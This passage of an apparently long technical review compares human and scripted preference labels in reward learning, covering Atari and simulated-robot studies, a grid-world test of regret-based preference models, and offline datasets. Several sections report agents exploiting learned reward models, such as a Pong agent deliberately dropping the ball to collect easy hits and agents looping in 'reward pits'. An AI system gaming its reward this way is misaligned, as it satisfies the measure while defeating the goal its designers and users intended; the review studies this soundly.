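Metcalf and colleagues found that agents performed better with human feedback at the start of training and better with synthetic feedback at the end. A scripted teacher with a constant error rate wouldn't obviously produce this reversal.

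### Fitting the faults to real teachers

Recent work still uses B-Pref's faults without checking them against people. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users who judged clips of walking robots as good or bad. Each user had different priorities, such as stability or energy efficiency. They applied one of the five B-Pref faults, chosen at random, to each label, at two levels that changed 16% and 28% of the labels.

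Because a new fault is picked for each label, all 30 users are unreliable in the same way. A user might be short-sighted about one clip and careless about the next, but no user is short-sighted throughout. Kim and colleagues' method groups users with similar preferences and pools their labels, which works well when the errors within a group are independent. If everyone in a group accepted near misses, pooling would increase the learner's confidence that near misses are good. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

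Huang and colleagues come closer, since they derived settings for a script from each person's button presses. But they didn't train one learner on a person's own feedback and another on a script with that person's settings. If the two learners scored similarly, the five settings would capture what matters about that teacher for that task. Without this test, a learner that learns well from the adjusted scripts may still fail with the people those scripts are meant to imitate.

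## Atari games and simulated robots: the same learner with human and synthetic labels

Christiano and colleagues measured the gap in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues measured it again in 2018, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, using nine games and a different learning algorithm. Learners trained on synthetic labels usually did about as well as those trained on human labels, or somewhat better. In a few tasks, human labels led to much better or much worse results, mostly because people gave credit or blame for things that the task reward ignored or counted for little.

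### A loop of acting, comparing and refitting

The 2017 system trained the agent, collected comparisons and refitted the reward model at the same time. For each comparison, the teacher watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie, or answered "can't tell". The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". People typically took three to five seconds to answer a query.

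To choose the pairs, the system kept three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the teacher those on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues went back to random pairs.

The system collected labels more often early in training than later. In the Atari games it collected 500 labels on the behaviour of an untrained agent, then lowered the labelling rate roughly in proportion to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the training time in millions of frames. The rate falls to half its starting value at 5 million frames and to a tenth at 45 million.

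Christiano and colleagues had to collect labels throughout training because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips it learned from. When they collected all the labels at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

The researchers also hid other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the screen and stopped telling the agent when a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, so it had to learn the goal from the labels.

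### Eight robot tasks, and an upright Ant

For the robots, people gave 700 labels per task, and the script gave 350, 700 or 1,400. Agents trained on 700 labels performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on the task reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as effective as 350 to 700 scripted ones. To save time, one of the researchers labelled two of the eight tasks, so outside contractors labelled only six.

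Agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than those trained on the task reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model makes the task easier to learn by giving credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward. If so, scripted labels can also give a learner some partial credit. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encouraged exploration may explain the difference.

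Human labels clearly outperformed synthetic labels on one task, teaching a four-legged robot called Ant to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to judge by speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. The task reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the contractors' labels.

A script could have followed the same rule, so the Ant result is better evidence for the researchers' instructions than for people's judgment. Contractors had similar rules for the other robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer movement to the right and use height to break near-ties. Like Muslimani and Taylor's guidance for the pole-balancing task, such rules keep people's aims close to the task reward.

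### What a human label was worth in Atari

Contractors gave 5,500 labels per Atari game. They first played the game for five minutes, then judged only what they saw happen in the clips. On most games, their labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 3,300 scripted labels (40% fewer), which would make a human label worth about 0.6 of a scripted one.

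The paper is inconsistent about how many labels the script gave. One sentence lists 350, 700 and 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots, but later in that paragraph the paper describes results with 3,300 scripted labels. Ibarz and colleagues list the 2017 scores at 3,300 and 5,500 labels, which fits the 40% comparison. The smaller numbers were probably copied from the robot experiments by mistake.

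The scores that Ibarz and colleagues list also show how little the exchange rate rests on:

| Game | 3,300 scripted labels | 5,500 scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 |

In four of these six games, the extra 2,200 labels made no difference to the rounded score. In those games, a human-taught agent that matched the script at 3,300 labels also matched it at 5,500, so we can't tell from its final score whether a human label was worth 0.6 of a scripted one or a full one. The number of labels mattered in Q*bert, but the human-taught agent never got past the first level of that game. The learning curves may have differed in speed even where they ended at the same score, and this comparison leaves out the seventh game, Space Invaders. Even so, the 40% figure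 only roughly describes some graphs and shouldn't be used to convert human labels into scripted ones in other tasks.

If the figure of 2,200 additional labels is right, their cost is small. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. At that rate, 2,200 labels would take a little over two hours and cost about $16.

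A longer version of the paper suggests that contractors' mistakes, inconsistency and uneven pace may explain the shortfall. Pace could matter because the Atari reward model learned from only the most recent 3,000 labels, so a large batch from one sitting could make up most of its training data. Christiano and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations, and the conference version leaves them out.

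### Help with passing cars

In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the game score with the same algorithm. That algorithm, a version of the actor-critic method A3C, explored by choosing actions partly at random, and random steering rarely gets a car past another one. Both the score and the script's labels therefore gave the agent little feedback until it could already pass cars. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, so the agent could improve before it had passed any cars.

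A better learner, DQN (the deep version of Q-learning), didn't need this help in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues trained it on scripted labels alone, and it reached about 1,400 to 1,600 points, while A3C had scored 0 with such labels. The agent that people taught in 2017 did about as well as DQN trained on the game score. Partial credit from people seems to have made up for poor exploration. In the 2018 comparison, which used a form of DQN, people no longer had an advantage in this game.

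Christiano and colleagues suspect that human feedback failed in Q*bert because short clips of the game are confusing. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colours, and in under two seconds it can be hard to tell which of two players is doing better. A script avoids this problem because it uses the points directly.

### Nine games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate a few games recorded by an expert game tester, then let it practise on its own. Without these demonstrations, preference labels produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need a lot of exploration, because the agent never showed any behaviour worth preferring. The agents taught by people and by the script started from the same demonstrations, so the comparison measures what each teacher's labels added to the demonstrations.

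Each game used up to 6,800 labels, and a second set of runs used half as many. After 50 million steps of training, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on the script's labels only in BeamRider, a shooting game. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues think partial credit probably explains the BeamRider result and much of the shortfall in the three games where human labels did worse.

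People also labelled new clips less often than the script did, about every six hours (roughly 1.2 million training steps) rather than every 100,000 steps. With human labels, an agent therefore had longer to exploit a fault in its reward model before new labels could correct it. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models with no further labels, predicted reward rose in three games while the actual score collapsed. They didn't test whether slower labelling contributed to the poorer results with human labels.

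### When partial credit backfires

In Pong, the player scores by getting a ball past an opponent, and in Breakout by hitting it into a wall of bricks. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, which seems sensible because a player has to hit the ball to score. But the agent learned that it could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit when play restarted.

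If the reward model has learned to give 1 for a hit and −0.5 for a lost ball, the agent gains 0.5 in predicted reward each time it loses a ball and hits the next one, and it can repeat this indefinitely. In Pong, each lost ball gives the opponent a point. Knox and Stone found the same kind of loop when people rewarded every step towards a goal, although here the reward was learned from comparisons instead of given directly by people.

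The short clips probably encouraged this. A 1.7-second clip often shows a hit but may end before the point that follows, and contractors were supposed to judge only what they could see. The 2017 instructions for Breakout also put hitting the ball ahead of breaking blocks. If the 2018 contractors were given the same instructions, the researchers caused some of the misplaced credit.

The Pong agent taught by people improved a lot with extra labels, whereas the agent trained on scripted labels solved the game with very few. The improvement is surprising if people had a bias towards hits, because extra labels might be expected to strengthen it. Perhaps the contractors preferred winning a point to hitting the ball when a clip showed both, and the reward model needed many comparisons to learn this, but the evidence is too thin to tell.

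The contractors also tried to encourage exploration, which might have helped in games where points are rare, by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in particular directions. Their labels instead produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a fruitless behaviour because the reward model scored it highly. Demonstrations were a better guide because they showed the agent a whole route to the points.

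These cases suggest that partial credit is safe when the rewarded behaviour leads towards the goal. Standing upright helps Ant to walk, and the agent in Enduro gets closer to a car on the way to passing it. In Pong, however, the agent could collect credit for hitting the ball while losing the game. A person who judges one short clip at a time can't easily tell whether the credit they give is safe, because the harm appears only when an agent repeats the behaviour for thousands of steps.

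### Why mistakes hurt most in Montezuma's Revenge

Human labels caused two problems in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of dangerous rooms. The first was that people marked clips down when the character died, although the game doesn't take points off for dying. The agent became passive, because exploring got it killed.

The second was error, which Ibarz and colleagues estimated at 5% to 10% of the human labels. They then added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates, without changing the goal behind those labels. Error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results with human labels in Breakout and Pong. A difference between the human labelers' aims and the script's goal is a better explanation.

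Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so most pairs of clips contain none and the correct label is a tie. Suppose only 30 of 1,000 pairs include a clip with points, and the teacher mislabels 5% of all pairs. If a mistake on a tied pair means preferring one of the clips, the reward model receives nearly 50 false preferences and fewer than 30 true ones. That is too few true preferences for the random errors to cancel out.

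Some apparent errors in the human labels may also reflect the difference in aims, as when a labeler deliberately prefers a clip without a death.

### Differences too small to matter

A NIPS 2018 reviewer of the Atari paper asked whether the script was a reasonable stand-in for a person, given that it might choose between clips worth 23 and 24 points. Something like this happened in Enduro, where very similar clips can differ by a single point and the script never labeled them equal. The reward model failed to learn many of these preferences, but it learned the important events, such as crashes, and the agent still played well.

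Over stretches of 25 steps in Q*bert, the reward model trained on human labels didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two, while the model trained on scripted labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models' predictions followed the game score closely. The agents trained with human and scripted labels also scored about the same, so the scripted labels' extra precision seems to have helped little.

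Another reviewer was more pessimistic about the same results and wrote that human labels seemed to do worse than scripted ones nearly everywhere. The reviewer couldn't tell whether this was because the labelers were inexperienced or because people in general are bad at giving preferences. The 2018 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because all its human labels came from contractors with no background in reinforcement learning.

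### One human run per game

Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues each had only one human run per game for the full set of labels, so their human results are much less certain than the scripted ones. Neither paper reports how many contractors took part. If only one or two people labelled Pong, the preference for hitting the ball may have been theirs alone.

A single run is unreliable evidence because this kind of training is unstable. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the 2017 system. Its simplest task was to move a dot to the middle of a square, and settings that had worked before succeeded in only one of three new runs. At that rate, a single human-taught agent would fail two times out of three even if human and scripted labels were equally good. Large differences with a visible cause, such as the dropped balls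 in Pong, are more believable than small differences in score. Rahtz's reproduction doesn't provide a second measurement of the gap, because its main milestones, listed in *learning from human preferences*, used scripted labels for the dot and Pong and human labels for a different task in Enduro.

Metcalf and colleagues later compared the two kinds of label over ten runs, with a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. Each run used 1,000 labels, the last of them at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000. The scores are fractions of what an agent trained on the task reward achieved:

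| Task | People, to step 190,000 | Script, to step 190,000 | People, after | Script, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The ten human-taught runs drew on the same pool of crowd labels, so they are not ten independent tests of human teaching. They do show that the gap can depend on when it is measured. Human and scripted teaching appeared to work equally well until labeling ended. After that, the agents relied on a fixed reward model, and the one trained on scripted labels guided them better, especially for standing.

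Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to steer an agent that is already close to the target behaviour. If they are right, a human label may be as useful as a scripted one while the robot is still flailing, but much less useful once it can nearly stand. Collecting 40% more labels wouldn't help at that point if people can't see the remaining difference.

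## A grid-world study of what people compare when they state a preference

The people who favoured any progress towards passing a car in Enduro may have valued something that the score leaves out, or they may have wanted exactly what the score rewards and judged each clip by where it was leading. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests the second possibility by checking whether people choose the clip that collected more reward or the one in which the agent's behaviour was closer to optimal. If they choose the clip closer to optimal, a careful person who shares the script's goal will still label some pairs differently from the script.

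### Summed reward and regret

Most preference learners assume that people compare the sums of reward collected within the two clips, as the perfect scripted teacher does. The alternative is that people compare regret, the return that the behaviour in a clip gave up relative to the best course. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V*(start) − (return + V*(end)).

Here V* is the highest return attainable from a state, and the return is the sum of reward within the clip.

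Suppose a goal is worth 50 and lies ten steps away, and each step costs 1. The best attainable return from the start is 40. One clip shows three steps towards the goal and another shows three steps away from it:

| Clip | Return | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | 43 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |
| Three steps away from the goal | −3 | 37 | 40 − (−3 + 37) = 6 |

A script that sums reward rates the two clips equally, but a person probably doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of choosing the first clip is 50% with summed reward and 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or about 99.8%, with regret.

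The models also make different predictions when a clip stops before the consequences arrive. Suppose one clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car hasn't lost any reward yet, so the summed-reward model favours it, while the regret model favours the second. Such differences should be most common where the reward is the same at every step until the end, as in chess or a race to a goal. In a walking task that rewards speed at every step, the sum already measures progress, so the choice of model probably matters less.

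If outcomes depend on chance, regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps of the clip. Each term is the advantage function with its sign reversed, calculated for the best policy instead of the agent's current one. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average therefore adds to a clip's regret, even if the ticket wins.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and taught them to drive a van around a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions gave all amounts in dollars, and the goal was to make the most money. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the trip. An ordinary road square cost $1 and a brick one cost $2, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock took $1 away.

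Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, choosing left, right, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The two models disagreed on many of the pairs. This made the test more sensitive, but it means the results don't show how often the models would disagree about ordinary clips.

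### People were closer to regret, but didn't follow it exactly

The researchers measured fit by the average cross-entropy penalty for each answer, so lower is better:

| Model | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, summed reward and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. These penalties correspond to a probability of roughly 54% for the person's answer under summed reward and 56% under regret. Adding a chance that people answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve either model.

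The stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Among these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which they should not have done if they only added up reward.

The model with fitted weights shows how people departed from regret. Regret gives a weight of 1 to the clip's reward, 1 to the value of its end state and −1 to the value of its start state. The fitted weights were 1.0, 0.94 and −0.53. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it had made, but they gave the value of its starting position only about half the weight that regret does.

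### What the two learners made of the answers

The researchers next used each model to learn a reward function from the human answers. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is the return from random driving and 1 is the best possible return. With only the first batch of answers, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the summed-reward learner scored −12.7.

This failure comes from an ambiguity in summed reward. If a learner adds 2 to the reward for every step, two three-step clips both gain 6 and the comparison between them stays the same. But a step whose reward was -1 now has a reward of +1, so the agent does best by driving around forever. Regret doesn't have this ambiguity, because changing which behavior is best also changes the regrets.

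To help the summed-reward learner, the researchers collected more comparisons, including pairs of clips in which the trip ended at different times. With the full data, both learners always scored above 0.9 when given about 180 answers or more. With roughly 18 to 91 answers, the regret learner reached that level more often. The difference in average score was significant for sets of about 36 and 91 answers, but not for about 18 (p = 0.076). So once the data had resolved the ambiguity, the regret learner's practical advantage was that it needed fewer answers.

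Simulations on 100 random grids gave a similar result. For each model, the researchers scripted a teacher to follow it and trained the matching learner on that teacher's labels. With 30 labels, the regret learner found a nearly optimal policy in 83 grids and the summed-reward learner in 73. With 300 labels, the counts were 97 and 86.

A script that compares regret can be a more informative teacher than a perfect script that sums reward. Suppose a gamble yields a reward of 11 or −10 with equal chance, and the safe choice yields 0. The script that sums reward ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last. It gives the same ranking if the win yields only 9, although the gamble is then no longer worth taking. The script that compares regret ranks both gambling clips above the safe one when the win yields 11, and below it when the win yields 9.

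A regret script, however, requires the best course from every state, which is easy to compute in a small grid but not in most robot tasks. Its advantage also depends on short clips. When the clips were 20 steps long and both scripts labelled without errors, the two learners did about equally well.

### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

If people do compare regret, the success of learners that assume summed reward needs explaining. Such a learner fits a number to each action so that the sums explain people's answers, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that these numbers are advantages. In the ten-step example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, though the true reward for both is −1.

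The mistake can be harmless or even helpful. With exact advantages, the best action in every state is worth 0 and all others are worth less, so the agent still heads for the goal. It also learns faster than with the true reward, because the value of each action immediately shows whether that action was right.

A learned advantage can be off by a constant, because comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine that constant. Adding 1.5 to every step in the example makes steps towards the goal earn 1.5 and steps away lose 0.5. The agent can then earn 1 every two steps indefinitely by walking back and forth, as in the loops that Knox and Stone found with direct human reward. A constant that is too low makes the agent end the task as soon as it can, even when it should keep going.

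Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids. They compared agents that added up the learned numbers as reward with agents that took the action with the highest number, as TAMER does. The constant doesn't affect the second kind. Results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the theory correctly predicted the direction of the difference from whether the best loop gained or lost reward. Including clips that continued after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, brought the constant closer to its correct value but didn't fully correct it. Scripts that followed regret gave all the labels in these tests, so the results show what would happen if people did the same.

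This mistake might also explain the Pong agent that dropped balls to collect easy hits. If contractors preferred a hit because it was the right move, it should have counted as 0 and a miss as less than 0. A reward model that scored hits above 0 could have given the agent a net gain from repeatedly dropping balls and collecting easy hits. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this, and the agent would behave the same way if contractors simply liked hits.

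Other researchers have designed learning methods that assume preferences reflect regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the preferences. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that regret-based methods assume the behaviour in every clip came from the best policy, so they can wrongly attribute the results of a poor policy to chance.

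### Getting people to answer as the learner expects

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer rather than change the learner to fit people. They showed one group of participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, taught a second group to calculate it, and reworded the question for a third. They compared each group with people who had received no such help and checked whether the answers led to better reward functions.

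| Change | Target model | Did answers move towards it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure for each clip | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one grid world, test in another | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
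| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing participants the figures worked even though nobody told them to use the information, but this method requires a known reward function, which training participants and rewording the question do not. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

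In one case, training people to follow summed reward made the learned reward worse, even though their answers matched summed reward more closely, as intended. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards. The paper attributes the worse result to the ambiguity in summed reward. Closer agreement with a scripted teacher is therefore not always an improvement, since people may give up information that their usual answers contain.

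Training in regret also did not carry over to the second grid world, where a spaceship had to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired people, and participants trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating. Training also had less room to improve people's answers, because untrained people's answers already matched regret fairly closely.

In a version of the delivery task with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers reworded the question for one group to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any luck on the way. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which leaves luck out, and did not move significantly towards the intended model.

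These effects are less certain than the p-values suggest. The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the tests treated all answers as independent, although answers from the same person are related.

### Do people know the best course?

To judge clips by regret, people have to be able to recognise the best behaviour. The delivery study made this easier by teaching participants the rewards and letting them drive the van on the same map before they judged any clips. The researchers had to teach the rewards because they couldn't have calculated regret without knowing the goal. But telling people to make as much money as possible may also have encouraged them to think about what would happen after a clip ended. The final sample included only the 35% of participants who passed the checks.

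The study is more convincing because the researchers designed the map so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. Regret still fit people's preferences better than summed reward. People probably used a rough sense of progress, which would also explain why they gave the starting position too little weight. This sense would be less useful with confusing clips like those from Q*bert.

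Two later proposals require less of people. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person adds the reward in a clip to the reward they expect to follow. In chess, for example, the person would judge a clip partly by how they think the game will go from its final position. The learner can recover what the person wants even if those expectations are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that people understand how the agent they are watching is likely to continue. Under all of these models, a person in the ten-step example would prefer the clip that moves towards the goal, provided they expect the agent to get there sooner from the nearer position.

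The spaceship experiment comes close to repeating the original finding with a new reward function. Regret fit untrained people's answers better than summed reward fit the answers of people trained in it. But the experiment used another small grid world in which participants had learned the rewards, and some of the same researchers ran it.

Evidence from richer tasks is less direct. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* rejected a clumsy robot even though it had the higher return. They may have noticed that it was likely to fail later, which would fit the regret model, or they may have disliked the way it moved.

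## Fixed datasets labelled twice, by people and by a script

The delivery-van study tested what people compare when they judge clips. Since 2023, several groups have studied how much people's way of judging matters for robots by having people and a script label the same recorded clips, training one agent on each set of labels, and comparing the agents' performance. They found that the gap depends heavily on which learner uses the labels.

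### What recordings hold fixed, and what they leave out

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of states and actions, and the agent doesn't act until researchers test it. In a preference study, researchers draw pairs of clips from the record and collect labels for them. They fit a reward model to the labels, use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and train a policy on the record with these rewards.

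With recordings, people and a script can label all the same clips, which isn't possible in live training. Researchers can also train as many agents as they like on one set of human labels, whereas the live Atari studies had a single human run per game. But any mistakes in those labels affect all the agents trained on them.

The drawback of a fixed dataset is that the teacher can't react to the learner. If the agent finds a way to exploit the reward model, no teacher sees it and adds labels to discourage it. Teachers also can't become stricter as the agent improves, or stop labelling once they are satisfied.

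Offline algorithms also keep the agent close to the recorded actions, because it cannot try other actions to see their results. This can hide bad labels, since an agent that mostly imitates recordings of skilled behaviour may score well even with a poor reward model.

### A simple reward model that did worse with people

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used 12 datasets of simulated robots. In four, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. In another four, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker moves forward, and in the rest, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. The researchers themselves labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset.

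They compared three reward models. The standard one looks at each step separately and counts all steps equally. The second also considers what happened earlier in the clip. The third, the Preference Transformer, considers earlier events and gives each step a weight as well, so the value of a clip is

G = Σ wₜ rₜ, summing over t = 1 … H.

Here rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, given everything in the clip up to that point, and wₜ is the importance of that step within the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a robot walks well for two steps and then falls, with predicted rewards of 1, 1 and −1. Equal weights give the clip a value of 0.33. If the fall has a weight of 0.8 and the other steps have 0.1 each, the value is −0.6. The model uses these values in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the plain sums.

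Scores on the hopper and walker datasets run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The standard model averaged 79.6 with scripted labels and 62.4 with human labels, and the second model fell from 85.6 to 71.0. The Preference Transformer scored slightly higher with human labels, rising from 80.1 to 83.7. Each score is an average of eight runs.

On these tasks, the Preference Transformer led the standard model by 21 points with human labels but was barely better with scripted ones. Researchers who tested only with the script would have missed most of that lead. About three-quarters of the standard model's drop from scripted to human labels came from one hopper dataset, where its score fell from 62.8 to 11.6.

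The gap was smaller for the robot arm, where all three models succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points less often with human labels than with scripted ones. In the mazes, the Preference Transformer scored about 50 with either set of labels, while the other two models scored lower with human labels.

### Why people and the script disagreed

Kim and colleagues also compared the human and scripted labels directly and found that they often differed in every task. In one pair of maze clips, the script chose the robot closer to the goal, although that robot had flipped over, and the person chose the other one.

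The script must have used distance to the goal in this case, because the maze's task reward is zero until the robot arrives. A script that used only that reward would have labelled most pairs of clips as ties. The rate of agreement therefore depends on both the reward researchers give the script and how people judge the clips.

Under the written instructions, labellers had to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. Similar rules applied to the hopper and the walker. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from rules that the script didn't have, as with the upright Ant in 2017. The labellers also knew robotics well, so these results don't show how ordinary users would do.

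The reported labelling times are doubtful. Several datasets with 500 pairs reportedly took ten minutes or less to label, which leaves at most 1.2 seconds to compare each pair of three-second clips.

### An offline algorithm that did worse with the script

The error can also go the other way. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, proposed a method called DPPO that trains the policy without a reward model. It measures how far the policy's actions are, on average, from the actions in each clip. If d⁰ is the distance to the preferred clip and d¹ the distance to the other, the basic version tries to maximise

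exp(−d⁰) / (exp(−d⁰) + exp(−d¹)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a negative distance in place of the return. It depends only on the difference between the distances, so a policy could move away from both clips without penalty. The full version therefore also rewards the policy for staying close to the preferred clip.

An and colleagues compared DPPO with the Preference Transformer's reward model combined with each of two offline algorithms. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kim and colleagues had used, never estimates the value of actions missing from the recordings. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates those values but deliberately keeps them low. On six datasets of running, hopping and walking robots, with human labels and five runs each, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL combination 67.8 and the CQL combination 62.2.

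With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL combination scored about the same as with human labels, but the CQL combination scored much lower. The three methods still ranked in the same order, so testing with scripted labels alone would have led to the same choice of best method but greatly underestimated how well the CQL combination does with human labels.

An and colleagues left out the maze tasks because of a bug in the test environment. In the recordings, the goal moves from one attempt to the next, but the tests use a single fixed goal. When the researchers corrected this, IQL's score on one maze dataset fell from 62.0 to 1.5, even with the task reward. The bug affects both agents taught by people and agents taught by scripts, so maze scores are weak evidence about either teacher.

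### Labels from about 100 crowd workers

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers saw instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in some pairs they had labelled themselves, and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy on those pairs.

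In a check on a driving task, the examples and the filter raised the workers' agreement with the researchers to 98%. The results therefore apply to carefully selected crowd labels, which may be much better than an untrained user's.

With IQL, crowd and scripted labels worked about equally well. Across nine datasets of running, hopping and walking robots, the standard reward model averaged 73.7 with scripted labels and 73.3 with crowd labels, and a transformer based on the one by Kim and colleagues averaged 69.9 and 69.1. On nine datasets of a simulated robot hand, the standard model did 4 points worse with crowd labels, and nearly all of that difference came from one hammering dataset.

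Other results from the robot hand show that a high score can be weak evidence of good labels. On a dataset of an expert policy twirling a pen, an agent trained with CQL scored −1.4 with the task reward, 138.3 with scripted labels and 121.1 with crowd labels. The scripted labels contain no information that the task reward lacks, so the large improvement must come from how the algorithm responds to differently shaped rewards. The 17-point difference between scripted and crowd labels is hard to interpret when the exact reward fails completely.

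### Atari and driving with crowd labels

For Atari, Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons per game and trained three agents with each kind of label, using a version of CQL:

- In Breakout, the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones.
- In Q*bert, it was 11,302 with the crowd and 8,171 with the script.
- In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the crowd's lead was between 0.1 and 2.1 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

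Yuan and colleagues say that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones, but only the Breakout result is clear. The Q*bert scores with scripted labels varied by about 2,400 points between runs, so three runs aren't enough to establish a lead of 3,100.

The Breakout result is the opposite of the 2018 live-training result, in which people taught the game clearly worse than the script did. Crediting the player for hitting the ball, as people do, may help an agent that learns from recordings, since many short clips contain no points and give the script nothing to compare. In live training, that credit could lead an agent to drop balls to collect easy hits. An agent that stays close to recorded play has less opportunity to do that. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it.

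The driving tests had three scenarios: cruising, turning left at a junction, and dealing with cars that cut in. The task reward, which the researchers had adjusted several times, combined eight bonuses and penalties, including 40 points off for a collision and 0.3 off for every step. Agents trained on crowd labels reached their destination in 71% of tests, compared with 63% for those trained on scripted labels and 70% for those trained on the task reward. Most of the crowd labels' lead over scripted labels came from the left turn, where the success rates were 70% and 52%.

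These results are useful because the researchers graded the agents by successful trips instead of by the reward that produced the scripted labels, which removes some of the script's usual advantage. But the agents again had only three runs per scenario, and the crowd's labels did no better than the script's when cars cut in.

### Ten labels copied to thousands of pairs

Fixed recordings also let researchers spread a few labels over a much larger dataset. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents VOTP, a method that starts with ten labelled pairs and adds its own labels to pairs drawn from a pool of 10,000 or 50,000. It uses a video model, trained on recordings of everyday human activities, to measure how similar two clips look.

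Suppose a teacher preferred clip A to clip B, and VOTP has to label clips C and D. Suppose also that C matches A with a weight of 0.4 and B with 0.1, while D matches A with 0.1 and B with 0.4. The evidence that C corresponds to A and D to B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence for the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so VOTP labels C as preferred. With more labelled pairs, it adds up this evidence over all of them and discards new labels when the total is too weak.

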